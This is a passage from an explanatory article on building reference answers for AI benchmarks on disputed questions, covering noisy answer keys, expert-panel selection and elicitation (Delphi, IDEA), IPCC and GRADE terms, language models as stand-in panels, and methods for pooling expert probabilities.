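With $s = 0.85$ and $\alpha = 0.15$, a score of 81.5% converts back to 95%. Medical statisticians have long used similar corrections. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) compares two of them. On a disputed question, $s$ and $\alpha$ are hard to find because finding them takes a better source of answers than the panel.

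The correction also fails when the system and the panel make the same mistakes. For the system that copies the panel, it gives an "actual accuracy" of 121%. A result above 100% is a useful warning. If the errors are independent, no system should score much above 85% on a long test, so a score of 93% suggests that the system shares the panel's errors or that the key is better than the organiser thought.

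An organiser can work out the highest and lowest possible scores without assuming independence. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) does this for diagnostic systems by matching the system's answers to the labels as closely as possible, then as poorly as possible. In the example, the system is wrong on 5% of questions. It scores 90% if the key is also wrong on all of those questions, and 80% if the key is right on all of them.

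Shared errors can change a score substantially even when the overlap is far from complete. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* includes a constructed example in which a new test detects 80% of real cases, while the reference test detects half of them and never gives a false positive. The new test's measured detection rate is the correct 80% if the two tests' errors are independent, but 96% if their results have a correlation of 0.4 among people who are ill.

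Many AI systems learn from labels written by experts similar to those on the panel, so they can acquire the panel's errors. A system can even outscore every expert just by learning how experts vote, with no more information about the patients. If 60% of radiologists call a certain kind of X-ray positive, a panel of five will have a positive majority 68% of the time, so a system that always answers "positive" scores 68%. An individual radiologist, who answers "positive" only 60% of the time, scores about 54%.

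An experiment on knee X-rays suggests that doubtful labels can inflate the apparent benefit of AI help. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), people labelled 50 images with and without help from an AI model. Independent radiologists later placed 23 of the images in a borderline grade. AI help raised accuracy against the original labels by 7.7 points on those 23 images and by 2.5 points on the other 27. Most of the measured gain came from images whose original labels were open to question.

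### Which system comes out ahead

People often use scores only to choose between systems, and then it may not matter that errors in the key lower every system's score. If those errors are independent of the systems' errors and a yes-or-no key is right with probability $q$, the difference between two systems is multiplied by $2q - 1$. A 10-point lead becomes 7 points when $q = 0.85$, and the better system stays in front. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* reports a similar result from simulations of medical tests. An imperfect reference strongly distorted the difference in accuracy between two tests only when one test's errors were closely correlated with the reference's and the other's were not.

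Wrong labels can change how real models rank, however. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) compared image classifiers on their original labels and on corrected ones. When a high proportion of the labels was wrong, the model that scored best on the original labels was less likely to be the best on the corrected ones.

In an early medical case, *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) studied systems that choose among 419 skin conditions from photographs. Several dermatologists had each written a ranked list of possible conditions for every case. The usual method gave a condition a weight of 1 for each first place, ½ for each second place and so on, then kept only the condition with the highest total as the reference answer. Stutz and colleagues instead used statistical models to generate many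 sets of probabilities that were plausible given the dermatologists' lists, and scored each system against the most probable condition in every set.

In one case the leading condition was sometimes haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, and sometimes melanoma, a dangerous cancer. One system's three suggestions included haemangioma but not melanoma. They contained the leading condition in 70% of the sets from one statistical model and 52% of those from another. A second system suggested both conditions, and its suggestions contained the leading one at least 99% of the time. An answer key listing only haemangioma would have given both systems full marks.

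In at least a quarter of the cases, the leading condition was seriously uncertain. Overall accuracy varied by up to 4% between the most and least favourable sets, which is enough to reverse the ranking of two closely matched systems. When Stutz and colleagues required systems to name exactly the top two or three conditions, scores dropped sharply and the order of the four systems changed. These results depend on how reliable the analyst assumes the dermatologists to be. Nobody knew the right value, so Stutz and colleagues tried a range, and scores were lower when they assumed lower reliability. Recruiting more dermatologists would reduce the effect of individual mistakes, but it can't add information that is missing from the photograph.

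Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, tested a simpler change, which is to keep the annotators' votes when calculating the score. They started from the *AUROC*, the chance that a system ranks a randomly chosen positive image above a randomly chosen negative one. In their version, an image that 60% of annotators call positive counts as 0.6 of a positive and 0.4 of a negative. If $p_i$ is that fraction for the image in position $i$ of the system's ranking, then

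$$\text{soft AUROC} = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j<i} p_j\,(1-p_i)}{\left(\sum_i p_i\right)\left(\sum_i (1-p_i)\right)}.$$

Take three images that five, three and none of five annotators call positive. The majority key makes the first two positive, so it makes no difference to the ordinary AUROC which of them a system ranks first: either way it is a perfect 1. The soft version gives 0.89 to a system that puts the unanimous image first and 0.71 to one that puts the split image first. (Even the ideal order falls short of 1, because part of the split image counts as negative.)

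Lionetti and colleagues compared four standard image-recognition networks on nine tasks, three about skin lesions and six about chest X-rays. On several tasks, the soft scores changed which network came first, often in favour of VGG-16, an older network. Ordinary AUROC predicted soft AUROC least well on one collapsed-lung task, with an $R^2$ of 0.465, where 1 would mean perfect prediction. Each $R^2$ is based on only four data points, one per network, so the individual values are unreliable. The more persuasive evidence is that the two scores also gave different rankings when they retrained the networks fully and when they used systems from a public leaderboard.

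Soft scores also gave steadier rankings across 13 tasks when the annotations were resampled. But a steady ranking can still be wrong, because if most annotators make the same mistake, their votes will favour whichever system repeats it. Soft scoring also treats vote shares as if they were probabilities. Later sections cover better ways to combine judgments and to score probabilities.

### When one answer is enough

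A single reference answer is adequate when a measurement or calculation settles the question. It is also reasonable when nearly the whole panel agrees and there is other evidence that such panels are usually right. It can even work on a test with some disputed answers, as long as errors in the key are small compared with the differences the organiser wants to measure.

*TamilEOT* (2026), which tests whether a system can tell when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished talking, shows how to check whether errors in the answer key limit scores. A listener reviewed 197 clips and put the labels' accuracy at 97.1% overall, with 99.3% where two labellers agreed and 93.5% where they did not. The best model scored about 86%, so errors in the key were not what limited its score. For a model scoring 96%, they could account for much of the gap to a perfect score, and the 97.1% estimate is itself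 uncertain because the listener also made mistakes.

For everything else, Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by agreement rate. They consider this essential when even experts score poorly, and suggest that on yes-or-no tasks an overall score below 80% is too weak a basis for judging a model by itself. The 80% line is best treated as a rule of thumb, since the size of the test matters as well. For each group, the organiser should report:

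- the agreement rate, the number of questions and the number of experts who answered each one;
- the share of positives, and their number if they are few;
- the scores of the system and of experts from outside the panel;
- the score of a trivial strategy such as always answering "yes".

The last item is an addition to their list, and it would have exposed the models' apparent lead on support devices. Publishing every expert's original answer, as Lionetti and colleagues urge, lets others regroup the questions or apply another scoring method.

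The groups also need careful labels. Results on unanimous questions measure performance on the easier part of the test, and a hospital may care most about the difficult part. Results on split questions measure agreement with a narrow majority, so calling them accuracy is misleading. If all five experts make the same mistake, the question goes into the unanimous group, which is the most trusted, and regrouping the questions will not reveal the mistake.

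## Choosing the experts and asking them

The minimum-wage example supplied the five economists' probabilities. A real organiser has to find experts and ask them for theirs, or take a reference answer from a published assessment, such as a climate report. A new panel can answer the organiser's exact question. A published assessment usually draws on far more work than one organiser could pay for, but it answers the questions its authors chose, in their wording and as of the time they wrote it.

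### Who should be on the panel

Most people would choose experts with senior posts, long experience and a good reputation, but these may not indicate who gives better estimates. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked 76 people about conditions on the Great Barrier Reef in the coming months, such as the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on one reef, and later compared the estimates with measurements on 13 questions. Academic title, age, employer, years of experience and self-rated knowledge did not predict accuracy. When the participants recommended experts, they named 85 men and 37 women, but the men's 80% ranges typically contained the true value only 61% of the time, compared with 81% for the women's slightly wider ranges.

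This is weaker evidence against credentials than it seems, because most participants worked in marine science or a related field, so the study largely compared experts with each other. Some of the tests of whether experience predicts accuracy also relied on a single question. Still, *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* (2022), a chapter on expert advice in conservation, lists several other studies with the same result. It also explains that experience helps when people face regular patterns and soon find out whether they were right, as chess players and weather forecasters do. An economist who estimates the effect of a minimum wage may never find out.

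The chapter defines an expert as anyone who knows a subject well enough to understand a question and answer it knowledgeably. For an answer key, the organiser can apply this definition by asking whether the person has read the main studies on the question. If the question is about wages, a famous economist who has never worked on them might fail this test, while a doctoral student who has just reviewed the literature would pass.

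A panel should also cover the rival schools in a field, because people who share a training tend to share its mistakes. Drawing names at random is risky when one school is small. If 10% of specialists belong to it, a random panel of ten will contain none of them 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). But inviting five experts from each school creates the opposite problem. Suppose the large school's experts give an average probability of 0.8 and the small school's give 0.2. The plain average is 0.5, as if the field were evenly divided, while weighting each school by its share of the field gives

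$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74.$$

The organiser can invite more of the minority than its share of the field, to hear its arguments, and then weight the answers to correct for this. The weights make the panel represent current opinion, which could be wrong. It seems best to admit people with fringe views based on their evidence rather than their conclusions. An unpopular school deserves a seat if it has published studies of the question that its opponents can check, but not otherwise.

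Conflicts of interest need a similar compromise. An economist whose study is the main evidence for one side knows that study better than anyone and has the most to lose if it is wrong. She can explain it to the panel without contributing a probability, or the organiser can calculate the reference answer with and without her probability and publish both. Anyone with a stake in a company whose AI system will take the test should stay off the panel.

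### How many experts are enough

Hemming and Burgman (2018), in *Who to Trust?*, call relying on a single expert "a terrible idea", but even a small panel can do better. In the reef study, groups of five to nine people were usually more accurate than the typical individual. The averaged answers of all 58 people who finished the exercise were no more accurate than those of the typical small group.

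Shared errors would explain this. If any two experts' errors have a correlation of $\rho$, then averaging $k$ experts reduces error as much as averaging

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent experts. With $\rho = 0.3$, five experts are worth 2.3 independent ones, nine are worth 2.6 and 58 are worth only 3.2. However many more the organiser recruits, the figure never passes 3.3. Someone who relies on different data or methods would add more than another dozen experts of the same kind.

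Larger panels are more useful when the reference answer is meant to record the spread of opinion. If 60% of a field would say yes, the vote share in a random panel of five has a standard error of 22 percentage points. It falls to 10 points with 25 experts and 5 points with 100.

Researchers at Google found much the same distinction by simulation. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes tests of thousands of ways to divide a budget, with 100 to 50,000 items and 1 to 500 raters per item. The researchers simulated two AI models that truly differed and checked how reliably each design detected the difference. The usual one to five raters per item were often too few, and designs often needed more than ten. Extra items generally helped more than extra raters for measuring how often a model matches the majority vote, but extra raters helped more for measuring how well it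 matches the full range of opinion. About 1,000 ratings in total could be enough if they were divided well between items and raters.

Other studies give very different numbers, largely because they measure different things:

- *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, for a fixed number of ratings, as many as 100 per item could make results more reproducible.
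- *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) took account of each rater's habits across items. The best number of raters then rose from 40 to 100 on one set of conversations and from 9 to 20 on a set of online comments.
- *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) favoured more items. Rating every document once ranked systems more consistently than rating half as many documents twice.

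Most of this evidence comes from subjective labels, such as whether a comment is toxic, and all of it concerns whether a result would repeat, not whether the key is true. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) shows that when a question has a correct answer, a bigger panel is not guaranteed to be more reliable. If a question is so misleading that each expert, judging independently, has only a 40% chance of getting it right, a majority of five is right 32% of the time and a majority of 25 only 15% of the time.

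About ten experts is a sensible target for a disputed factual question. Hemming and colleagues recommend recruiting 10 to 12, because about a quarter of their participants dropped out between rounds. Beyond that number, an organiser would usually do better to spend the money on more questions, unless the answer key is meant to show how expert opinion is distributed.

### Delphi and IDEA

Having chosen the experts, the organiser could put them in a room and ask for an answer. The trouble is that senior or confident people tend to dominate, and juniors may keep a correct objection to themselves. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the *Delphi method* early in the Cold War to avoid this. A Delphi exercise goes as follows:

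1. A facilitator sends each expert the same questionnaire.
2. The experts answer separately and give their reasons.
3. The facilitator returns a summary of the answers and reasons without names.
4. The experts read it and may change their answers.
5. The facilitator repeats the process until the group agrees, the answers stop changing or a fixed number of rounds is over.

In medicine, people mostly use Delphi to reach consensus. *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels* (Pantanowitz, Manko and colleagues, 2026) notes that there is no agreed definition of consensus. It cites a review in which most Delphi studies had no formal criterion for consensus, though most of them declared it anyway. Agreement after several rounds may show that the experts have learned from one another, or only that those in the minority grew tired of explaining their answers. An organiser who wants to preserve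 a factual dispute has no reason to keep running rounds until the experts agree.

The *IDEA protocol* (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) keeps Delphi's private answers and feedback but drops the aim of consensus. Soares, Colson and colleagues, in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, compare it with four alternatives for healthcare decisions. Applied to the minimum wage, it has four steps:

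1. *Investigate.* Each economist reads the question and the evidence, asks about anything unclear, and privately sends the facilitator a probability with reasons.
2. *Discuss.* The facilitator shows everyone the five probabilities under code names. The economists question the reasoning and point out missing studies, by email or in a meeting. The facilitator asks those at the extremes, A and E, to explain themselves.
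3. *Estimate.* Each economist privately sends a second probability, which may be the same as the first.
4. *Aggregate.* The organiser combines the second-round probabilities with a formula and keeps the individual ones.

The formula removes the pressure to agree because no group member has to accept a single final judgment. This reason comes from *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation*, a paper by the repliCATS project, which used IDEA to predict whether published research findings would hold up when others repeated the studies.

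A panel is worth having because its members judge independently, and private first estimates preserve that independence. If economist A speaks first and says 0.9, B and C may move towards A before they have worked out what they think. The organiser then has three high numbers based mainly on one person's evidence, and can't tell this from the numbers alone. Recording the first estimates lets the organiser see who moved, how far and in response to which argument.

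The aim of the discussion matters too. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* describes an experiment by Postmes and colleagues (2001) in which groups chose a job candidate. Members had to share what they knew to identify the best candidate, whom only 11% of them favoured beforehand. Among groups that had first made a poster together, a task that required agreement, 22% chose correctly, compared with 67% of groups that had first debated a new tax law.

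The reef study shows the kinds of mistakes such a discussion can fix. One participant had estimated 60 starfish per two-minute survey tow, then looked at the data again and changed the estimate to 0.6. The measured density was 0.14. Another participant had misplaced the reef on the map. People who revised their best estimates moved closer to the truth in a median of 67% of cases. Between the rounds, the share of true values inside a typical group's 80% ranges rose from 69% to 77%. However, the groups' best estimates improved in only about half of the cases in which they changed. No group revised its answers without seeing feedback, so a second look alone might have produced some of these gains.

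### Wording the question

"How likely is it that the minimum wage cost jobs?" gives an expert too much freedom. For a yes-or-no question, an organiser could write:

*In January 2024 State X raised its minimum wage from $10 to $12 an hour. Was employment among its 16- to 19-year-olds in 2025 more than 1% lower than it would have been without the rise?*

1. *Think about the evidence that the answer is no. What is the lowest probability, from 0% to 100%, that you could reasonably give to "yes"?*
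2. *Think about the evidence that the answer is yes. What is the highest probability that you could reasonably give to "yes"?*
3. *What is your best estimate of the probability that the answer is "yes"?*

*Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* uses this format of a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate. The best estimate comes last because people who give it first tend to stay too close to it when they choose the bounds. Only the best estimate goes into the key. For a one-off event like this, the bounds have no exact meaning and serve mainly to make the expert consider both sides.

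A quantity needs a fourth part. After asking for the lowest plausible percentage change in employment, the highest and the best estimate, the organiser adds:

4. *How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true change lies between your lowest and highest values?*

*Assessing the probability of introduction and spread of avian influenza (AI) virus* used the same four parts to question experts about poultry farms. When people are asked for a 90% range, the range typically contains the answer half the time or less, according to *Improving the Reliability of Judgements*. Experts are less overconfident when they choose a range and then say how sure of it they are.

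The organiser can then convert all the ranges to the same level so that the experts can compare them. If an expert gives a best estimate $b$, a lower bound $l$ and an upper bound $u$ with confidence $m$, the bounds at confidence $c$ are

$$l_c = b - (b-l)\frac{c}{m}, \qquad u_c = b + (u-b)\frac{c}{m}.$$

Suppose an economist's best estimate is a fall of 1.5%, and she is 50% confident that the true value lies between a 4% fall and no change. Scaled linearly to 80% confidence, her range runs from a 5.5% fall to a 0.9% rise. She may not think a rise is plausible, so she should see the converted range and have a chance to change it before the second round. Linear scaling is a convenience for the discussion and doesn't show how likely she thinks each value is. An organiser who needs the probability of a fall of more than 1% should ask for that as well.

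The same form can include a few *seed questions*, whose answers the organiser knows. These measure each expert's accuracy, which the organiser can use when combining the judgments.

### Taking the answer from a published assessment

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has its authors express uncertainty with two sets of terms. *Likelihood* terms stand for ranges of probability:

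| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

If the IPCC calls a statement "likely", a system that gives it a 70% probability and one that gives it 95% are both consistent with the IPCC. The reference answer should therefore be the whole range that "likely" covers, since picking the midpoint would add precision the IPCC didn't claim. The reports are even more useful when they attach a likelihood to a range of values for a quantity. For example, the 2021 report on the physical science gives a best estimate of 3 °C for the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C.

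The IPCC's *confidence* terms run from "very low" to "very high" and reflect both the strength of the evidence and how far it agrees. The 2007 assessment equated "high confidence" with about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct, but guidance from 2010 dropped the numerical values, so an organiser who converts "high confidence" to 0.8 today is making up the reference answer. Readers also can't tell from the published term how much the authors disagreed. Hemming and colleagues observe that the IPCC's policy is to ask groups to reach consensus, but that it gives them little advice on how to do so.

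Medical guideline panels commonly use *GRADE*, which rates the certainty of the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies usually at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for problems such as biased methods, conflicting results, imprecise estimates or missing studies, and may raise it for reasons such as a very large effect. In the migraine example, a review could report with moderate certainty that drug X prevents two more migraine days a month than drug Y. The organiser can use the estimate and its margin of error as a reference answer, and the rating as the answer to a question about the strength of the evidence. "Low certainty" means that the true effect may be quite different from the estimate, not that the drug probably fails. GRADE panels also label recommendations as strong or weak, but these labels depend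 partly on what patients value.

The Clark Center at the University of Chicago regularly asks a panel of several dozen economists at leading US universities whether they agree with statements about policy. It publishes each economist's name, vote and confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. The votes show the spread of opinion among these economists, as the votes at the St. Gallen breast-cancer conference do for oncologists. In 2013 the panel voted on whether a federal minimum wage of $9 an hour would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs. About a third agreed, about a third disagreed and about a quarter were uncertain. The word "noticeably" may account for part of the split. The panel also voted on whether the increase would be a desirable policy, a question an organiser should leave out of a factual key. The confidence scores aren't probabilities, since an economist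 can be very confident that the evidence is inconclusive.

For the early benchmark *ClimateX* (2023), Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth collected 8,094 statements from the IPCC's latest reports and asked language models to name the confidence level the IPCC had assigned to each. Models then were right at most 47% of the time and overstated confidence in statements that the IPCC rated low or medium. This is a useful test of whether a model knows how experts judged the evidence, but a model could fail it by disagreeing with them for good reasons.

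Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, gave models the studies behind 100 medical reviews and compared the models' conclusions with the reviewers'. The 24 models were overconfident and, unlike the reviewers, not sceptical enough of poor evidence. A model given the studies has less need to rely on memory, though it may still have memorised the review.

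Memorisation is a serious problem for any answer key taken from a published source. The IPCC issued those reports between 2021 and 2023, so newer models have very likely had the chance to learn the statements along with their confidence labels. An organiser can reword the statements or compare a model's scores on assessments published before and after its training cutoff. If the two sets are equally difficult, much lower scores on the later set would suggest that the model had memorised the earlier one.

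When a reference answer is out of date, a correct response can be marked wrong. For example, a system with access to a 2025 trial may correctly contradict a reference answer based on a 2022 review. Evaluators should therefore ask either "What did the reviewers conclude in 2022?" or "What does the evidence show now?" Only the first question has a reference answer that will stay correct.

### Letting language models stand in for the panel

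Asking a language model is faster and cheaper than asking experts. Pantanowitz and colleagues tried this with a Delphi study in which 24 experts had used a scale of 1 to 7 to answer 180 questions about the future of AI in pathology up to 2030. They counted the experts as agreeing on a question if the middle half of the ratings spanned no more than one point, which was the case for 141 questions (78.3%).

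The researchers put the same questions, reworded as statements, to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3 five times each. They repeated this at three settings of *temperature*, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. For every model and temperature, the five runs agreed on more questions than the experts did, from 83.3% to 100% of them. At temperature zero, the five runs of GPT-4o agreed on all 39 questions that had divided the experts, as did those of Llama 3.

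These results don't show that the models had settled those 39 questions. At a temperature of zero, a model nearly always picks its most probable next word, so asking it five times adds little to asking it once. If five independent experts who are each right 70% of the time all say yes, even odds rise to about 69 to 1, by the same calculation as for the geologists with separate surveys. Five copies of one answer from an equally accurate source raise them only to about 2.3 to 1.

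Raising the temperature makes the runs differ, but they still come from one model with one set of training data. Averaging many runs removes the random variation but not the model's consistent errors. In the formula for panel size, $\rho$ is close to 1, so five runs count as roughly one expert. Pantanowitz and colleagues warn that the runs are not independent expert opinions and that higher concordance does not show greater validity.

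They also report that the models agreed better with the experts at higher temperatures, citing fewer statistically significant differences. This is weak evidence, because more scattered answers make a real difference harder to detect. GPT-4o's median rating equalled the experts' on 46.1% of questions at a temperature of zero and 46.7% at 0.7. The models may also have seen the original study, which was freely available online. The researchers collected the answers in 2024 from models that are now several generations old, so newer ones might well match experts more closely. Repeated runs still wouldn't be independent, though, and forecasts about 2030 can't be checked yet. Using several models from different companies would probably help somewhat, but they learn from much of the same text.

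A more promising use of models is to read what experts have already written. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (Cheng, He and colleagues, 2026) tries this on high-temperature superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance at temperatures the standard theory can't explain. Physicists have argued about the mechanism for decades. The researchers selected the 10% most cited papers from each year between 1950 and 2025, nearly 18,000 out of 179,538. A model scored how strongly each abstract supported each of nine mechanisms, from 0 to 5, and 5,446 papers had at least one score above zero.

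The results matched much of what specialists already accept, such as the growth in support for magnetic explanations after copper-based superconductors were discovered in the 1980s. To check stability, the researchers reworded the instructions, paraphrased the abstracts, changed the models' temperature setting and switched models. The overall pattern stayed the same, and switching models changed the results most. But all five models came from OpenAI, so the test probably understates how much the choice of model matters. It also used only 50 papers, drawn at random from the full collection. About 30% of that collection had any score above zero, so perhaps 15 of the 50 papers discussed a mechanism at all.

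Turning those scores into a reference answer would require several more decisions. Papers on copper-based materials outnumber those on other families, so a simple total mostly reflects which materials physicists chose to study. When Cheng and colleagues gave more weight to highly cited papers and newer techniques, support for some mechanisms shifted noticeably. Neither set of weights measures which mechanism is correct, and the researchers caution that citations do not necessarily track scientific truth. The model also didn't fully separate what a paper found from how its authors interpreted it. The method can give an organiser a map of the rival schools and the evidence each relies on, which is a good starting point for deciding whom to invite.

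## Combining the experts' judgments

The organiser has to combine the experts' judgments into one reference answer. The method depends on whether the experts gave probabilities or votes, and on how much the organiser knows about their accuracy.

### Averaging probabilities

The simplest way to get one pooled probability is to take an average. If expert $i$ gives the probability $p_i$ and has the weight $w_i$, with the weights adding up to 1, the *linear pool* is

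$$p_{\text{lin}} = \sum_i w_i\,p_i.$$

With equal weights, the five economists' probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 give 0.56.

The *logarithmic pool* averages log-odds instead. A probability $p$ corresponds to odds of $p/(1-p)$, so 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{log}}}{1-p_{\text{log}}} = \sum_i w_i \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

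The economists' odds are 9, 4, 1.5, 0.43 and 0.25. Their logarithms average 0.35, which corresponds to odds of 1.42 and a probability of 0.59. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) describes these two pools as by far the most studied.

The linear and logarithmic pools differ most when one expert is nearly certain. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), one expert gives an event a probability of 0.001 and another gives it 0.5. The logarithmic pool is about 0.03, while the linear pool is about 0.25. An expert who answers exactly 0 forces the logarithmic pool to 0 whatever the others answer, so the organiser should set limits on the experts' probabilities in advance, such as 0.01 and 0.99.

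The linear pool makes sense if the organiser believes that one of the experts is right but doesn't know which. Its result also doesn't depend on how the organiser divides up the possible answers. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives an example with three possible answers. One expert assigns them 60%, 36% and 4%, and another assigns them 75%, 5% and 20%. Written as odds, these are 15:9:1 and 15:1:4. Their geometric mean is 15:3:2, so the logarithmic pool gives the first answer 75%. If the organiser merges the other two answers into "something else", the same calculation gives the first answer 68%. The linear pool gives it 67.5% either way.

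The logarithmic pool handles new evidence better than the linear pool. Suppose a new study's result was twice as likely if the minimum wage cost jobs as if it didn't. Each economist should double their odds that it cost jobs. The logarithmic pool comes to 0.74 whether the organiser pools the five updated probabilities or doubles the odds of the old pool. The linear pool comes to 0.68 the first way and 0.72 the second. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* calls the logarithmic pool's property of giving the same result both ways external Bayesianality.

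Another way to choose between the pools is to compare their worst cases. Suppose the organiser scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer, so that scores closer to zero are better. The economists' scores average −0.73 if the answer is yes and −1.08 if it is no. The logarithmic pool beats that average by 0.20 in both cases. The linear pool beats it by 0.15 if the answer is yes and 0.26 if it is no, so its guaranteed advantage is smaller. With a score based on squared errors, however, the linear pool has the best guarantee.

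The logarithmic pool seems the better default for a panel that has seen the same evidence and discussed it, because the organiser will probably need to update the answer. The linear pool is safer when some experts may have carelessly given extreme numbers.

### Extremizing, and the cost of shared errors

Suppose two economists start at even odds, and each reads a different study that raises their probability to 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. If the studies are independent, somebody who had read both would multiply the odds to get 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. Both pools give 0.8. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) explains that averaging two forecasts double-counts the information the experts started with, which pulls the result too far towards the starting probability.

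*Extremizing* pushes the pool back outwards by multiplying its log-odds by a factor $a$ greater than 1:

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{ext}}}{1-p_{\text{ext}}} = a\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{log}}}{1-p_{\text{log}}}.$$

A factor of 2 moves the economists from 0.59 to 0.67.

The best factor depends on how much the experts' information overlaps. Suppose $n$ equally accurate experts start at even odds, and their log-odds contain normally distributed errors with a correlation of $r$ between any two experts. Then the best factor is the effective number of independent experts, $a = n/(1+(n-1)r)$, from section 4's formula for panel size.

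Five economists with independent errors would justify a factor of 5, which gives a pooled probability of 0.85. If they all made the same errors, the factor would be 1 and the pooled probability would stay at 0.59. The factor of 2 corresponds to a correlation of 0.375 between their errors.

Ignoring shared errors can make the combined probability far too extreme. Ten experts whose errors correlate at 0.5 provide only as much information as about 1.8 independent experts (10/5.5). If all ten give a probability of 0.7, treating them as independent produces a combined probability of 0.9998, while counting them as 1.8 experts produces 0.82.

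*Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) studies a pool very similar to the logarithmic one. It proves that, on any non-trivial problem, pushing the pool slightly outwards is more likely to improve it than to worsen it, which may be why extremizing does well on large sets of real forecasts. The proof does not guarantee an improvement on any particular question. For estimates of quantities, *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) shows that extremizing by a fixed factor can be better than plain averaging.

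Extremizing can give badly wrong answers if the organiser uses the wrong starting point. If only 10% of wage rises of this size cost jobs, and two economists with separate evidence each put the probability for this one at 30%, their combined evidence justifies 62%. But a formula that moves estimates away from 50% lowers the 30% to 16%, because 30% is below 50%. The organiser should move the estimate away from the base rate instead. Overconfident experts give answers that are already too extreme, so those answers may need an extremizing factor below 1.

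The best way to choose the factor is to see which value would have worked best on earlier questions with known answers. Without such questions, the organiser should probably leave the pool unadjusted, especially after a discussion in which everyone read the same studies.

### Weighting experts by their record

So far every expert has had the same weight. Roger Cooke's *classical model* (1991) instead weights experts by their performance on seed questions. For the minimum-wage panel, a seed question could be about teenage employment in another state, with the answers checked against figures that the statistics office has collected but not yet published.

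Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the procedure. For each seed question, an expert usually gives three numbers: one that the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These divide the possible values into four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. Here are two invented economists who each answered 20 seed questions:

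| | Lowest bin | Second bin | Third bin | Highest bin | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | |
| First economist | 2 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Second economist | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0.006 |

The second economist's ranges were too narrow, so eight true values fell outside them instead of two. To get the *calibration score*, the organiser calculates how far the observed shares $s_k$ are from the expected shares $p_k$ on $N$ seed questions:

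$$T = 2N\sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}.$$

The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a $T$ at least this large by chance, according to a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

An expert could be well calibrated by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an *information score*:

$$I = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{4} p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{r_{ik}}.$$

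Here $r_{ik}$ is the share of a background range that bin $k$ covers on question $i$. The background range includes all the experts' numbers and the true value. Experts who give narrower ranges get a higher score.

An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information, and experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight. The organiser chooses the cutoff that gives the combined forecast its best score on the seed questions, then uses the weights in a linear pool. Calibration scores vary by factors of hundreds, so they usually determine which experts get most of the weight. If the second economist had twice the information score of the first, the first would still get about 99% of the weight.

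Seed questions need to come from the experts' own field. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment in which teachers at a technical training institution did significantly better than their students on technical questions. Geography questions would probably not have shown which group to trust on technical matters. Good seed questions are hard to find. Hanea and Nane call the method "fairly demanding" in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*.

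### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

The argument for measuring experts' performance is strong. Colson and Cooke (2018) report in *Expert elicitation* that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 applications were statistically accurate. In the 45 published studies that Calleo reanalysed, 75% of the 453 experts had calibration scores below 0.05.

It is harder to show that the weights improve the answer. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* describes a comparison in which Cooke's weights scored higher than equal weights in 44 of 45 cases. It also gives two reasons to discount this result. The weights were set by calibration times information on a set of seed questions, and the comparison then scored both methods by the same product and on the same questions. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert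 judgment*, found a similar advantage in 32 of 33 later studies when they scored both methods on the questions used to set the weights.

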